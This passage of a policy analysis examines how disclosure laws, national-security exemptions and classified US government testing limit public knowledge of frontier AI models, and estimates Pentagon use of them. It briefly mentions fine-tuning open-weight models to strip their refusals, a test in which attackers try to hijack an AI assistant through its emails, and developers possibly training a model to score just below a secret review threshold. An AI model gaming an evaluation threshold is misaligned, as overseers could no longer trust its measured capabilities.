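California does not appear to have changed the redaction, contract or federal-activity clauses since the law took effect, but it has passed two related laws. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that one sets criteria for independent organisations that verify AI, while the other creates a register of AI auditors by 2029 and bars unregistered auditors from carrying out the audits it covers. As Xinhua describes them, these laws regulate auditors but do not require frontier developers to hire one. They could still make it easier for the legislature to add that requirement later, and a registered auditor with a security clearance could check redactions that a state official could not.

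Illinois has become the third state with such a law. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups all three as laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares state bills with international rules and finds them similar. Publishing a safety protocol, "often in redacted form", is one of the most common measures.

Federal law could still displace all of this. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* mentions, as background to New York's law, President Trump's executive order aimed at limiting state AI regulation. But an executive order cannot repeal a state statute. In June 2026, two House members, one from each party, released a draft bill that would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims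 To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Large developers would instead have a federal duty to address and disclose catastrophic risks. Kelley (2026), in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, says the proposal also aims to write existing federal AI programmes into law.

Congress does not seem to have passed it, since New York is unlikely to have opened registration in November for a law it could not enforce. If Congress does pass something similar, what the public can see will depend on the exceptions in the federal duty, and Congress will probably be more willing than California was to exempt the NSA's suppliers.

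Incident reports can also go to the federal government instead of a state without pre-emption. California's emergency office may let developers follow a federal incident-reporting rule instead of the state's if the federal rule is at least as strict. The federal rule need not require developers to report to California, so if a federal agency kept the reports secret, California might not see them. New York has a similar option but requires developers to send the state copies at the same time.

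### Three kinds of model

The simplest case is a frontier model that a company sells to everyone, including armies. In the EU, the AI Act applies under both readings of Article 2(3), because the company does not sell the model exclusively for defence. The public gets the training summary and possibly summaries of the framework and model report, and the AI Office can read the rest. California also requires a published framework and transparency report, and New York will require the same from January. An army's engineers can read everything the public can and, if they are building on the model themselves, the documents that the AI Act requires for firms doing so. But no document has to name the army as a customer or describe what it does with the model.

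The disclosure rules are harder to apply to a model variant altered for classified government work. If the developer supplies the variant only to American agencies, it never enters the EU market and the AI Act does not apply to it. If a European intelligence service buys it, the developer's obligations depend on how Article 2(3) is read. Under the literal reading, the developer must cover the variant in its documentation for the AI Office. It would probably add to the existing file rather than start a new one, because the Commission's guidelines treat a developer's later changes to its model as part of the same model's lifecycle. Under the broader reading, the developer can leave the variant out, and the office may not know that it exists.

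In California, a developer must publish a new transparency report for a variant that is a "substantially modified version" of an existing model. The statute does not define that phrase, and each large developer must explain in its framework how it decides. A broad change to what a model refuses should count as substantial under a law about catastrophic risk, because refusals are one of the main safeguards against misuse. A company might reasonably argue, however, that a model which handles secret documents more willingly has no new dangerous abilities. If the change does count, the developer must publish the report, with any redactions, and keep the full text, though a federal contract could remove both requirements.

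If a defence contractor takes a frontier model whose weights are freely available and trains it a little further so that it stops refusing military requests, no one would have to publish a report on the altered version, even without a national-security exemption. California's duties apply to a company that has itself used, or intends to use, enough computing power to train a frontier model, and light retraining uses far less. Under the EU guidelines, someone who modifies a model normally takes on a developer's duties only after using more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. The original developer's report would still be public, but it would describe the model before its refusals were removed.

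Whether the duties on general-purpose models apply to a model built only for a state probably depends on who trains it. If a European defence ministry trains the model itself and keeps it, the duties most likely do not apply, because the ministry has not sold anything. Recital 97 does treat a developer's model as on the market once the developer puts into service its own system built on the model, but the ministry could reply that Article 2(3) exempts the system. If a company trains the model for the ministry under contract, the company has made a commercial sale. On the literal reading, it must then write the documentation, publish the training summary and, above the threshold, report to the AI Office. A narrow model, such as one that only interprets radar images, would not be general-purpose, so these duties would not apply to it on any reading.

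In the United States, the states cannot regulate a model that a federal laboratory trains for itself. New York makes this explicit by limiting its definition of a "person" to nongovernmental bodies, and California could not fine a federal agency. A private contractor that trains a frontier model for the Pentagon does have duties, subject to the contract clause in California, but they may be light. If the contractor and its affiliates have combined revenue of $500 million or less, its public report need only cover basic facts such as release date, languages and intended uses. The contractor does not have to publish risk assessments, test results or a framework.

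### What developers have published about government variants

Developers have published short announcements about their government variants but little that resembles a test report. Anthropic's June 2025 announcement of Claude Gov is among the more informative. The models were meant to refuse less when handling classified material and to be better at understanding intelligence documents, working in languages important to national security and interpreting cybersecurity data. The announcement gives the direction of each change but not its size. For example, its description would fit a drop in refusals from 2 per cent of classified requests to 1 per cent, or from half to none.

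Anthropic has also disclosed that its usage rules differ between customers. In June 2024 it announced that it could let selected government bodies use its models for foreign intelligence analysis, which its ordinary usage policy did not allow. Its restrictions on designing weapons, domestic surveillance and malicious cyber operations stayed in place at the time. This disclosure is useful because some of a model's safeguards are contract terms, and a test report covers only those built into the product through training and filters.

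OpenAI's most specific statement came in February 2026, when it described its agreement to supply models for classified Pentagon networks. It said it would run its own safety systems and would not hand over models without safety training. This is relevant to the dispute over the clause The Intercept found, which asked for "minimal refusal rates". But a model with safety training can still refuse fewer requests than the commercial version, and OpenAI gave no figures comparing the two.

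No developer is known to have declared a national-security redaction about a government variant. This proves little, because a company can redact only a document it publishes, and the announcements of these variants were not legal filings. Claude Gov launched about seven months before California's law took effect, so its release did not require a report. Later versions might require one if they changed substantially.

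On its page about complying with SB 53, Anthropic supports a national transparency law and writes of powerful AI systems that "the public deserves visibility into how they're being developed". It could apply that principle to Claude Gov by running its standard public tests on the government version and publishing the results beside those for the commercial one. This would not expose any secrets. The tests for help with biological weapons, for example, use no classified documents from the customer. If the scores matched, that would be evidence for the company's claim that Claude Gov went through "the same rigorous safety testing".

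California law gives the attorney general some leverage over what developers say about safety. Since January 2026, it has barred them from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their frontier models or how they manage it, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. If a company made a claim about these risks in a new government variant, the attorney general could demand the tests behind it. A missing report is harder to pursue because outsiders can't tell whether the developer judged the changes too small to need one, a contract forbade it, or the developer broke the law.

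## Classified government testing of commercial frontier models

The US government tests many of the models that developers report on, so its findings could help the public check what companies write about their own products. Until mid-2026 the main tester was CAISI, a civilian unit that was free to publish. An executive order has since let the NSA decide which models are capable enough at cyberattacks to need early government review, and has made the tests classified.

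### What CAISI published

In May 2026 CAISI, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release. In its announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, NIST reported that CAISI had completed "more than 40" evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. CAISI published far fewer evaluations than it completed.

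CAISI's predecessor, the AI Safety Institute, published two reports on American models in late 2024, both written with its British counterpart. One covered an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the other OpenAI's o1. The testers had access before release, but the reports came out after the models were on sale.

Since taking its new name in 2025, CAISI seems to have published separate evaluations only of Chinese models. It reported on DeepSeek's models in September 2025 and later on Kimi K2 Thinking, made by the Beijing company Moonshot AI. In May 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and estimated that the best Chinese models trailed the best American ones by about eight months.

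That makes about five public reports by the time of the announcement, or at most one for every eight evaluations. The share may be even lower, because NIST's phrase "more than 40 such evaluations" seems to cover only those done under agreements with developers. CAISI tested the Chinese models without such agreements, so only the two reports from 2024 would count. However, 40 evaluations need not mean 40 models, since CAISI may have tested the same model several times. NIST has not published a list that would settle either question.

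In 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the institute access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests. Under the agreements of May 2026, CAISI can also test in classified environments. Developers often give it versions with their safeguards reduced or removed, and they would have good reason to object if it published everything it got those versions to do.

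### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, three days before his memorandum on AI for national security. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave officials 60 days to set up a testing scheme. The Treasury, the NSA and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency were to lead the work, and they had to consult the Commerce Department through NIST's director. The order does not mention CAISI.

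The scheme has five steps:

1. Officials develop a classified benchmarking process, meaning a set of tests and a way of scoring them, to measure the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models.
2. The NSA's director, after consulting other officials, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building qualifies.
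4. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly to help operators of critical infrastructure strengthen their defences.

The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public gets it. The order does not limit how long the partners can have exclusive access. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* mentions an earlier draft that reportedly gave the government 90 days for its review.

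Step two is loosely worded. On a strict reading, the NSA's director sets the threshold and "the Federal Government" decides whether a particular model meets it. In practice the NSA controls both decisions, because it sets the threshold for a test that only people with clearance can see.

The scheme is voluntary on paper. Section 3(c) provides that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Officials therefore cannot use this part of the order as their authority to block a release. But the provision does not rule out licensing under other laws, because another section preserves whatever powers agencies already have under them.

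The order classifies the benchmarking process and makes the government's access to a model subject to confidentiality and nondisclosure requirements, which would naturally cover a company's weights and trade secrets. It does not make the scheme's rules secret, such as how long a review lasts, who conducts it and what a company must do to qualify as a trusted partner. But it does not require anyone to publish those rules or to tell the public which models the NSA has designated.

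### The restrictions of June 2026

A week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government implemented the order. According to Gizmodo's account of the report, one of the officials was Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and CAISI was expected to keep testing models internally. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. The White House did not confirm the pause.

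If officials did order a pause, it was not complete. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), dated 8 July, is a 21-page report on a Chinese open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its weights. UK AISI / CAISI (2026), published on 23 July, is a joint assessment of another Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3. Officials may have lifted the pause by then, or it may have applied only to American models. The second explanation fits the record better, since CAISI does not appear to have published a separate report on an American model either before or after June. In that case, the pause would have made CAISI's existing practice mandatory.

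The GLM-5.2 report nevertheless contains some of the most useful government data on American models, because CAISI used three of them for comparison. One was Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had supplied only to selected organisations. CAISI switched off the American models' outer safeguards and ran them on ExploitBench, a public test of whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's code into working attacks. Mythos Preview scored 57.2 per cent, GPT-5.5 40.7, Opus 4.8 38.1 and GLM-5.2 21.4. The government thus published a restricted American model's hacking results a month after the reported pause, in a report about a Chinese model.

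On 12 June the Commerce Department's export-control bureau gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with a directive that led the company to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide, according to Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026). Protect Democracy is a nonpartisan group that was suing the government, and its account draws partly on a complaint in another lawsuit. The group also says the bureau had never before used this power to control access to a model. The government first restored access to Mythos 5 for an undisclosed set of trusted partners, then lifted the controls entirely on 30 June.

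On 26 June CNBC reported that OpenAI was limiting its forthcoming models to government-vetted partners at the government's request. Protect Democracy found no public order behind the request.

The two cases show how little the disclaimer in section 3(c) constrains the government. Commerce acted under export-control law, which the disclaimer doesn't cover. OpenAI agreed to a request, but it might not have felt free to refuse after seeing a competitor lose its main products in an afternoon.

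The public learned of the Anthropic directive because Fable 5 was already on sale and customers noticed when it stopped working. If the government had made the same demand a month earlier, before the release, customers would have had no outage to notice.

### The unpublished framework

The White House finished the access framework by its deadline of 1 August and decided not to publish it. Axios reported this on 3 August, quoting an unnamed official who said that being unclassified did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Some companies went through the document with officials at meetings the next day. Protect Democracy points out that other companies knew no more than the public.

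Most of what outsiders know about the contents comes from people briefed on those White House discussions, whose accounts Protect Democracy collects in its brief:

- The framework covers closed models with advanced capabilities that could pose a risk to national security, but apparently defines neither term clearly.
- It leaves out open models altogether.
- During a 30-day review, the model stays in a high-security environment, the government logs access to it, and even the company's own employees face restrictions on using it.
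- Officials from several parts of the administration conduct the review.

If these accounts are right, the framework may be broader than the order, which concerns only cyber ability. A model that is unusually good at designing pathogens but poor at hacking could pose a risk to national security without reaching the NSA's threshold. Developers who were not in the meetings cannot tell which test applies without seeing the text.

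The framework's exclusion of open models helps explain why CAISI still reports on Chinese ones. Anyone can download GLM-5.2 and measure what it can do, so keeping a government evaluation secret would protect very little. The framework covers closed American models before their release, when only the developer and those it chooses can test them.

CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still unpublished in September. By then, companies were submitting models for review under rules that their competitors, customers and investors could not read.

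### The freedom-of-information lawsuit

On 7 August Protect Democracy asked four agencies for the framework's text, its legal authority and the names of the companies involved. It requested the same information about GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse for software flaws set up under the same executive order. None of the agencies had produced a record by 1 September, when the group sued. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) lists the defendants as the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, and the Commerce and Treasury departments.

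The lawsuit initially seemed to work. The government handed over 132 pages within two weeks, although the researcher and AI critic Gary Marcus thought they revealed the framework only "very partly" (Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). The two sides also reached an agreement, and Protect Democracy narrowed its request to a few kinds of document.

On 30 October, the government refused to release any of the records. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* notes that this was despite the September agreement. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the letter and the accompanying index, which lists each record and the reason for withholding it.

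| Withheld records | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The framework, dated 31 July 2026 | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| A draft executive order on AI security, dated 24 May 2026 | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI companies identifying trusted partners | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

The numbers refer to exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act. Exemption 1 covers properly classified records. Exemption 3 covers information that another statute protects, and here the government relied on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Exemption 4 protects confidential commercial information, and Exemption 5 protects privileged communications inside the government.

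The claim that the framework is classified is hard to reconcile with the official who implied in August that it was not. That official may have been speaking loosely, or the framework may have been classified from the start, in which case the people at the August meetings needed clearances. A third possibility is that somebody classified the document after Protect Democracy asked for it, which Executive Order 13526 allows only document by document and under the direction of a senior official. The letter also oddly refers to "grave damage to national security", whereas the order requires "serious" damage for secret information and "exceptionally grave" damage for top secret.

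The other two grounds for withholding the framework look weaker. The 2015 act mainly protects information about cyber threats and defences that companies share with the government, so it does not obviously cover a rulebook the government wrote for companies. Exemption 5 protects internal deliberation more readily than a finished policy, especially one that officials have gone over with outsiders. But the government also claims the presidential communications privilege, which can cover final documents.

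The government has a better case for withholding some of the partner messages. It argues that the names come from confidential customer lists the companies submitted, and a list of hospitals and banks with early access to a hacking tool would interest criminals. Still, it is a strong claim that not one sentence in the 46 pages can be released.

The messages in the index run from 25 June to 17 September, so the government was clearing partners five weeks before it finished the framework. The record the government identified as covering the scheme's legal authority is a draft executive order from May, which suggests there may be no separate legal opinion. The index lists no terms of participation for GOLD EAGLE.

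No court appears to have ruled on these exemptions by early December. If one does, the outcome will probably depend on Exemption 1, because courts defer heavily to officials on classification.

### Models rejected or pulled back

The reviews may have gone further than the June cases. In December, VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than outsiders had known, and occasionally slows them down. According to the article, the administration "has rejected or pulled back several models". VandeHei compared this to "a secret regulatory regime" and could not say why officials kept it hidden.

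The Axios report of 6 December does not name a model, company or date, or identify who told VandeHei. "Several" might include Fable 5, Mythos 5 and the OpenAI models, all of which the government restricted in June. But at least some of the cases are probably new, because VandeHei was writing about unreleased models and Fable 5 was already on sale. Rejection might mean that the NSA told a company not to release a model, asked it to add safeguards first, or only advised against release.

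The difference matters because section 3(c) states that the order creates no mandatory approval requirement, yet the power to reject models is close to a licensing power. If companies complied voluntarily, the order's text is accurate but describes the arrangement poorly. If they had no real choice, officials must have relied on some other legal authority, which is one of the things Protect Democracy is suing to learn about.

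VandeHei calls the approach "smart, proactive thinking" and says the NSA is the only federal agency with the skills to test top models. He may be right about the reviews, but the secrecy is a separate issue. The government could announce that it had delayed a model over its hacking abilities without explaining how the model hacks.

### The cryptography findings

One set of findings became public within months. Over the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. According to VandeHei, the companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work, partly for fear that China would steal it.

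The public heard nothing until 2 December, when the NSA and several technology companies announced that one or more important cryptographic protocols were weaker than people had believed. Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply. Three days later OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement that their researchers had independently found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect newer standards designed to resist quantum computers.

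A Reuters story, carried in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), gives the fullest account of the pause. Two unnamed people said that all three companies had stopped AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request, Anthropic in October and Google in November. The NSA was also considering three further rules:

- People in the AI industry would need US security clearances for sensitive cryptography work.
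- The agency would get a first look at any significant code-breaking result.
- Companies would limit their customers' ability to find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms.

Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. On 8 December the NSA disputed the reports that it had asked for a pause (Barrett 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). VandeHei's article and the Reuters story both say the NSA made the request, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said publicly that the government was right to decide how such research proceeds. The agency may be distinguishing between asking for a pause in cryptography and slowing AI in general.

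There is a good case for keeping the mathematics secret for a while. Security researchers routinely withhold a flaw until its victims can fix it, and replacing the encryption in millions of devices takes years. But this does not justify keeping the government's request or its draft rules secret. Banks and software companies could have started replacing old encryption sooner if they had known in October that three leading AI companies were worried about it. The NSA eventually published a warning and guidance, faster than the companies had expected.

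Critics doubt that secrecy will work. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that foreign companies would do the research that Americans could not: "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." One of the Reuters sources said that the pause had already delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and cited estimates that Chinese models were only 90 days behind American ones. *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* (Geller, 2026) reports that large companies and independent experts argued that the controls would hurt national security.

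The clearance rule would also change who may read the results. Most of the companies' discoveries now belong to them, not the government, so officials ordinarily cannot classify them. If the NSA received a first look and only cleared staff could do the work, much of that work might become government information. Companies can now reverse a decision to withhold findings, but they would be legally barred from disclosing classified ones. One source told Reuters that non-American cryptographers could lose the right to read their own research if it were classified.

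OpenAI and Anthropic have limited how much their public models will help customers find weaknesses in widely used cryptography. These limits also prevent independent researchers from using the models to check the companies' assurance that there is no immediate threat.

### The case for a secret benchmark

The best reason for classifying the NSA's tests is that a foreign government could learn from them what American officials can detect. A cyber benchmark may include unpatched software flaws or techniques that the NSA itself uses. If an adversary knew which abilities the agency measured, it could concentrate on others. A developer who knew the score that triggers a review could train a model to score just below it.

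These are strong reasons to hide the test questions but weaker reasons to hide every result. For its report on GLM-5.2, CAISI used several private tests, including 30 malicious requests about hacking and a simulated office in which attackers try to take over an AI assistant through its emails. CAISI kept the questions private but described what each test measured and published the scores, so developers learned where the model was weak without learning how to pass the tests.

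Whether to publish the threshold is harder to decide. Publishing it would invite developers to aim just below it, but keeping it secret prevents outsiders from checking whether the NSA treats similar models alike. Protect Democracy emphasizes this problem because, it argues, the administration has used regulation to reward and punish companies before, including AI companies that refused certain uses of their technology. The government could partly address this concern by naming each covered model once it was on sale. Adversaries would learn only that the NSA thought the model was good at hacking, which they could probably learn from the model's published test report anyway.

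None of this justifies secrecy for the access framework, which contains rules for companies rather than tests for models. Protect Democracy listed people who already needed to see those rules. California legislators were voting on AI standards without knowing what the federal government required. Investors and businesses were making commitments that a 30-day review might disrupt. Independent evaluators wanted to know whether the government was already looking for the same faults. If the seven pages contain something sensitive, such as the layout of a secure testing facility, officials could redact it.

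NIST has meanwhile continued to publish work on how to test models. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes a platform, launched in July, that grades models' performance in selected areas. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) covers a test of the risks that models pose in chemistry, which a private company produced with the unit, by then apparently renamed CAISSI. In November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invited comments on draft guidance for measuring how much AI helps people do things they could not otherwise do. Outsiders can therefore read a good deal about the testing methods the civilian unit favors but almost nothing about American models' results.

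### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain's institute faces the same security problem but still publishes under its own name. Some findings from its pre-release tests also appear in the developer's own report, as they did for Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

The joint assessment of Kimi K3 shows how much a government can reveal about a cyber test. British and American evaluators published it four days before Moonshot was due to release the model's weights. They tested the model in a simulated company network, where a complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack once in ten attempts. The strongest American models averaged 28.5 steps. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution on the target, while the best models did so in about 20 of 41 cases.

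The evaluators also listed their simulation's limitations. It had no defenders, it did not penalise the model for setting off alarms, and its designers had built in a route for the attacker. These details help readers judge how far the result applies to real networks, and they are of very little use to an attacker.

Publishing findings is easier for Britain partly because its institute depends on companies' cooperation and does not decide whether an American model may go on sale, so its reports don't have to justify a government decision. The NSA's findings may lead to a delay, and publishing them could start a dispute with the developer. But a government has more to explain when it can hold back a product than when it only advises.

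The British arrangement still rests on policy rather than a legal right. The institute can withhold findings, and a company that disliked its reports could stop supplying models early. But the arrangement shows that a government can test closed American models before release and tell the public something about the results. CAISI's name on the Kimi K3 assessment shows that American evaluators can do the same when officials allow it.

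### Exemption, classification or choice

National-security exemptions in AI laws explain very little of this secrecy, because no federal law requires the government to publish its tests of commercial models. The exemptions the government cites against Protect Democracy come from the Freedom of Information Act, which covers federal records of every kind.

| What the public cannot see | Main cause |
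| --- | --- |
| The NSA's tests and threshold | Classification, under Executive Order 14409 |
| CAISI's results on American models | Mostly choice, though some tests are classified |
| The access framework | Choice in August, with classification claimed since October |
| The names of trusted partners | Claimed classification and commercial confidentiality |
| Models rejected or pulled back | Unknown |
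| Details of the cryptography findings | The companies' choice, under government pressure |

The framework is the clearest sign that these causes can overlap. Officials first chose not to publish it, then defended that decision in court by saying it was classified. A press secretary could have released it in August, but releasing it now requires someone to declassify it or a judge to reject the classification claim.

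A state law, California's Senate Bill 53, may fill part of the gap. A developer that gives a model to a trusted partner, such as a bank or power company, for everyday use probably has to publish a transparency report under the law, even if the public cannot buy the model yet. Giving a model to the NSA only for testing does not trigger this requirement. If the administration rejects a model before any partner receives it, the developer never has to publish a report, and the public may not learn that the model existed.

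## How much frontier model use and testing goes unreported

Nobody has published a figure for how much frontier model use or testing is not publicly reported, and the US government may not have one either. But the Defense Department, the largest exempt user, releases some numbers in speeches and press statements that allow a rough estimate. More than half of the federal staff who use frontier models probably work for the department, and the department's users make up well under 1 per cent of users worldwide. Far fewer people use the models on classified networks, and their number is much harder to estimate.

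### Why no exact figure exists

AI use can be measured by the number of users, prompts or projects, or by the money spent, and each measure gives a different answer. Civilian agencies count "use cases" because OMB requires them to, but the Pentagon has no such requirement. Developers do not routinely publish how much of their traffic comes from militaries or intelligence services.

The Defense Department's April 2021 list of its AI projects had at least 685 entries, including 232 run by the Army and 33 by the Marine Corps, according to C4ISRNET's *Hundreds of AI projects underway as Defense Department eyes future combat* (2022). The list left out classified projects and those paid for from operations and maintenance funds, as Nextgov's *DOD's AI portfolio skews toward research, GAO reports* (2022) explains. The second omission would matter more today, because the military often pays for software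 subscriptions from those funds.

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2022) recommended that the department write a plan for a complete inventory of its AI. GAO closed the recommendation as implemented after the department gave OMB a high-level roadmap with milestones. The closure doesn't show that the department completed the inventory.

The next public evidence came in April 2026, in GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions*. Auditors chose civilian examples of AI purchases mostly from public inventories, but for the Pentagon they had to review a classified list of "over 200 AI-related activities" with officials. That is about a third as many entries as on the list from five years earlier, but the department is unlikely to have cut its AI work that much. The new list probably groups the work into larger units, or was never meant to be complete.

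Unclear responsibilities are part of the problem. The Defense Department inspector general's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) found that the policy defining the AI office's role was two years overdue and that the delay had confused officials. The office got its charter in November 2024, but in August 2026 officials told GAO that they were still revising it and expected to finish by April 2027. According to GAO, the department also has not fully identified which of its employees do AI work.

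### The users of GenAI.mil

The best public numbers are for GenAI.mil, the Pentagon platform that gives about 3 million service members, civilian staff and contractors access to commercial models. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that approved versions of ChatGPT and Grok were added on 31 August. All three are cleared for sensitive but unclassified information. Software can count log-ins automatically, which may be why the Pentagon can report its users more easily than its projects.

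The number of people who had used GenAI.mil rose quickly. It was over 1.3 million in May, according to *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, published by the War Department (President Trump's new name for the Defense Department). DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026) reported 1.5 million by June, and Kelley's *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (2026) reported almost 1.7 million by early July.

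It is less clear what these figures measure. *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (Constantin, 2026) describes the June figure as a count of daily users, a much stronger claim than DefenseScoop's, and gives 80,000 as the number of users at the December launch. But James Mazol, a senior Pentagon official, used 80,000 as the number of people in the department using generative AI when Trump returned to office, almost a year before GenAI.mil existed.

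Two September figures for GenAI.mil use conflict. Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*, quotes Mazol saying that 1.7 million people had used the platform, about half a million of them "pretty much every day". That same week, Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, reported more users in a single week than Mazol gave for the platform's whole history. Mazol may have been repeating the July total, from before ChatGPT and Grok were added. The weekly figure might also count people twice if they used two of the models. A range of 1.7 to 2 million people covers both reports.

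Most of these people probably use the platform lightly. In its May statement, the War Department reported "tens of millions of prompts" in five months. Even 100 million prompts would average fewer than 80 per person, or about one every two days. In the same statement, the department reported "hundreds of thousands" of AI agents, programs that carry out several steps of a task on their own. A week earlier, an official had put the number at 100,000. The department has not said whether its prompt count includes requests generated by agents, which could far outnumber those typed by people.

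### Contracts and classified networks

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. The combined limit is $800 million, but the department may have spent much less. It used "other transaction agreements", which are mostly exempt from ordinary federal purchasing rules. GAO notes that these can attract companies that avoid government work but also risk "reduced accountability and transparency".

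The department disclosed even less about its next set of deals. On 1 May 2026 it announced agreements to put technology from eight companies on its classified networks: SpaceX (which now owns xAI), OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. It calls these networks Impact Levels 6 and 7. Level 6 is for information up to secret, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026). The announcement gave no prices and described how the military would use the technology only in phrases such as "augment warfighter decision-making".

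Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, asked for the contract terms in a July letter. Warren (2026) complained that the department had given neither Congress nor the public details "beyond that they allow the technology to be used on classified systems" for lawful operations. She also asked why the department had chosen Reflection, which had not yet released a model to the public. If Reflection supplied a model to the military first, people with clearance could be using a model that outside researchers had never tested.

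Mazol said in September that the department would extend its use of frontier models to its secret and top secret networks and to special access programmes, which are closed even to most people with top secret clearance. DefenseScoop reported the same week that more than 100,000 personnel already use Maven, a classified military software system that draws on commercial frontier models. According to GAO, one of Maven's functions is to find potential targets in satellite and aerial images for people to assess.

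European governments publish fewer figures on their use of frontier models. In January 2026 the French armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement that gives its services access to models from the French company Mistral, on infrastructure France controls. The announcement did not include a number of users. If the ministry's roughly 270,000 staff took up the models at the same rate as the Pentagon's workforce, about 150,000 people would be using them. That is only an illustration, since the French services may have adopted the models much more slowly. Even without its national-security exclusion, the EU AI Act would not require the ministry to publish the real number, because it does not require civilian ministries to publish how many of their staff use a chatbot.

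### An estimate by four measures

The table compares the Pentagon's public figures with those for civilian government and commercial use. The commercial figures are OpenAI's from 2025, chosen because they are simple and public: 800 million weekly ChatGPT users, 2.5 billion prompts a day and revenue of about $13 billion. Commercial use has grown a lot since then, so military use is smaller relative to it than the table suggests.

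| Measure | Pentagon figure | Share of federal total | Compared with OpenAI in 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 1.7 to 2 million | About half to two-thirds | About 0.2 per cent of weekly users |
| Prompts | Under 100 million in five months | Unknown | Under 0.03 per cent of the daily rate |
| Contract ceilings | $800 million | Nearly all | At most 6 per cent of revenue |
| Listed projects | Over 200, or 685 in 2021 | 5 to 16 per cent | No comparable figure |

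The Pentagon's share of federal users depends on how many civilian staff at other agencies use frontier models. Roughly 1.5 million civilians work for those agencies, not counting the Postal Service. If all of them used a frontier model, the Pentagon's 1.7 million users would still be 53 per cent of the total. If 57 per cent of them did, the same rate as at the Pentagon, its share would be two-thirds. But the Pentagon's figures include contractors and the civilian ones do not. Counting civilian agencies' contractors would lower the Pentagon's share, perhaps to below half.

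The Pentagon appears to account for almost all federal spending on frontier models, mostly because OpenAI and Anthropic offered their products to civilian agencies for a dollar per agency in 2025, and Google charged even less. The companies set those prices to win customers, so civilian spending does not reflect how much civilian staff use the models. The Pentagon's spending figure is also incomplete because it leaves out models the military uses through other contractors' software, such as Maven.

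By project count, however, civilian agencies listed 3,611 AI uses in 2025, Government Executive reported, against a few hundred known at the Pentagon. The comparison is poor because the military lists are old or incomplete and both counts include many kinds of AI besides frontier models. If the Pentagon listed uses at the civilian rate per employee, it would have about 7,000 entries, or two-thirds of the federal total.

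Counting people is the best of these measures, because both sides use roughly the same unit and the main assumption is easy to test. A survey of civilian staff would resolve most of the uncertainty. However, a headcount still gives equal weight to a sergeant filling in a travel form and an analyst choosing targets.

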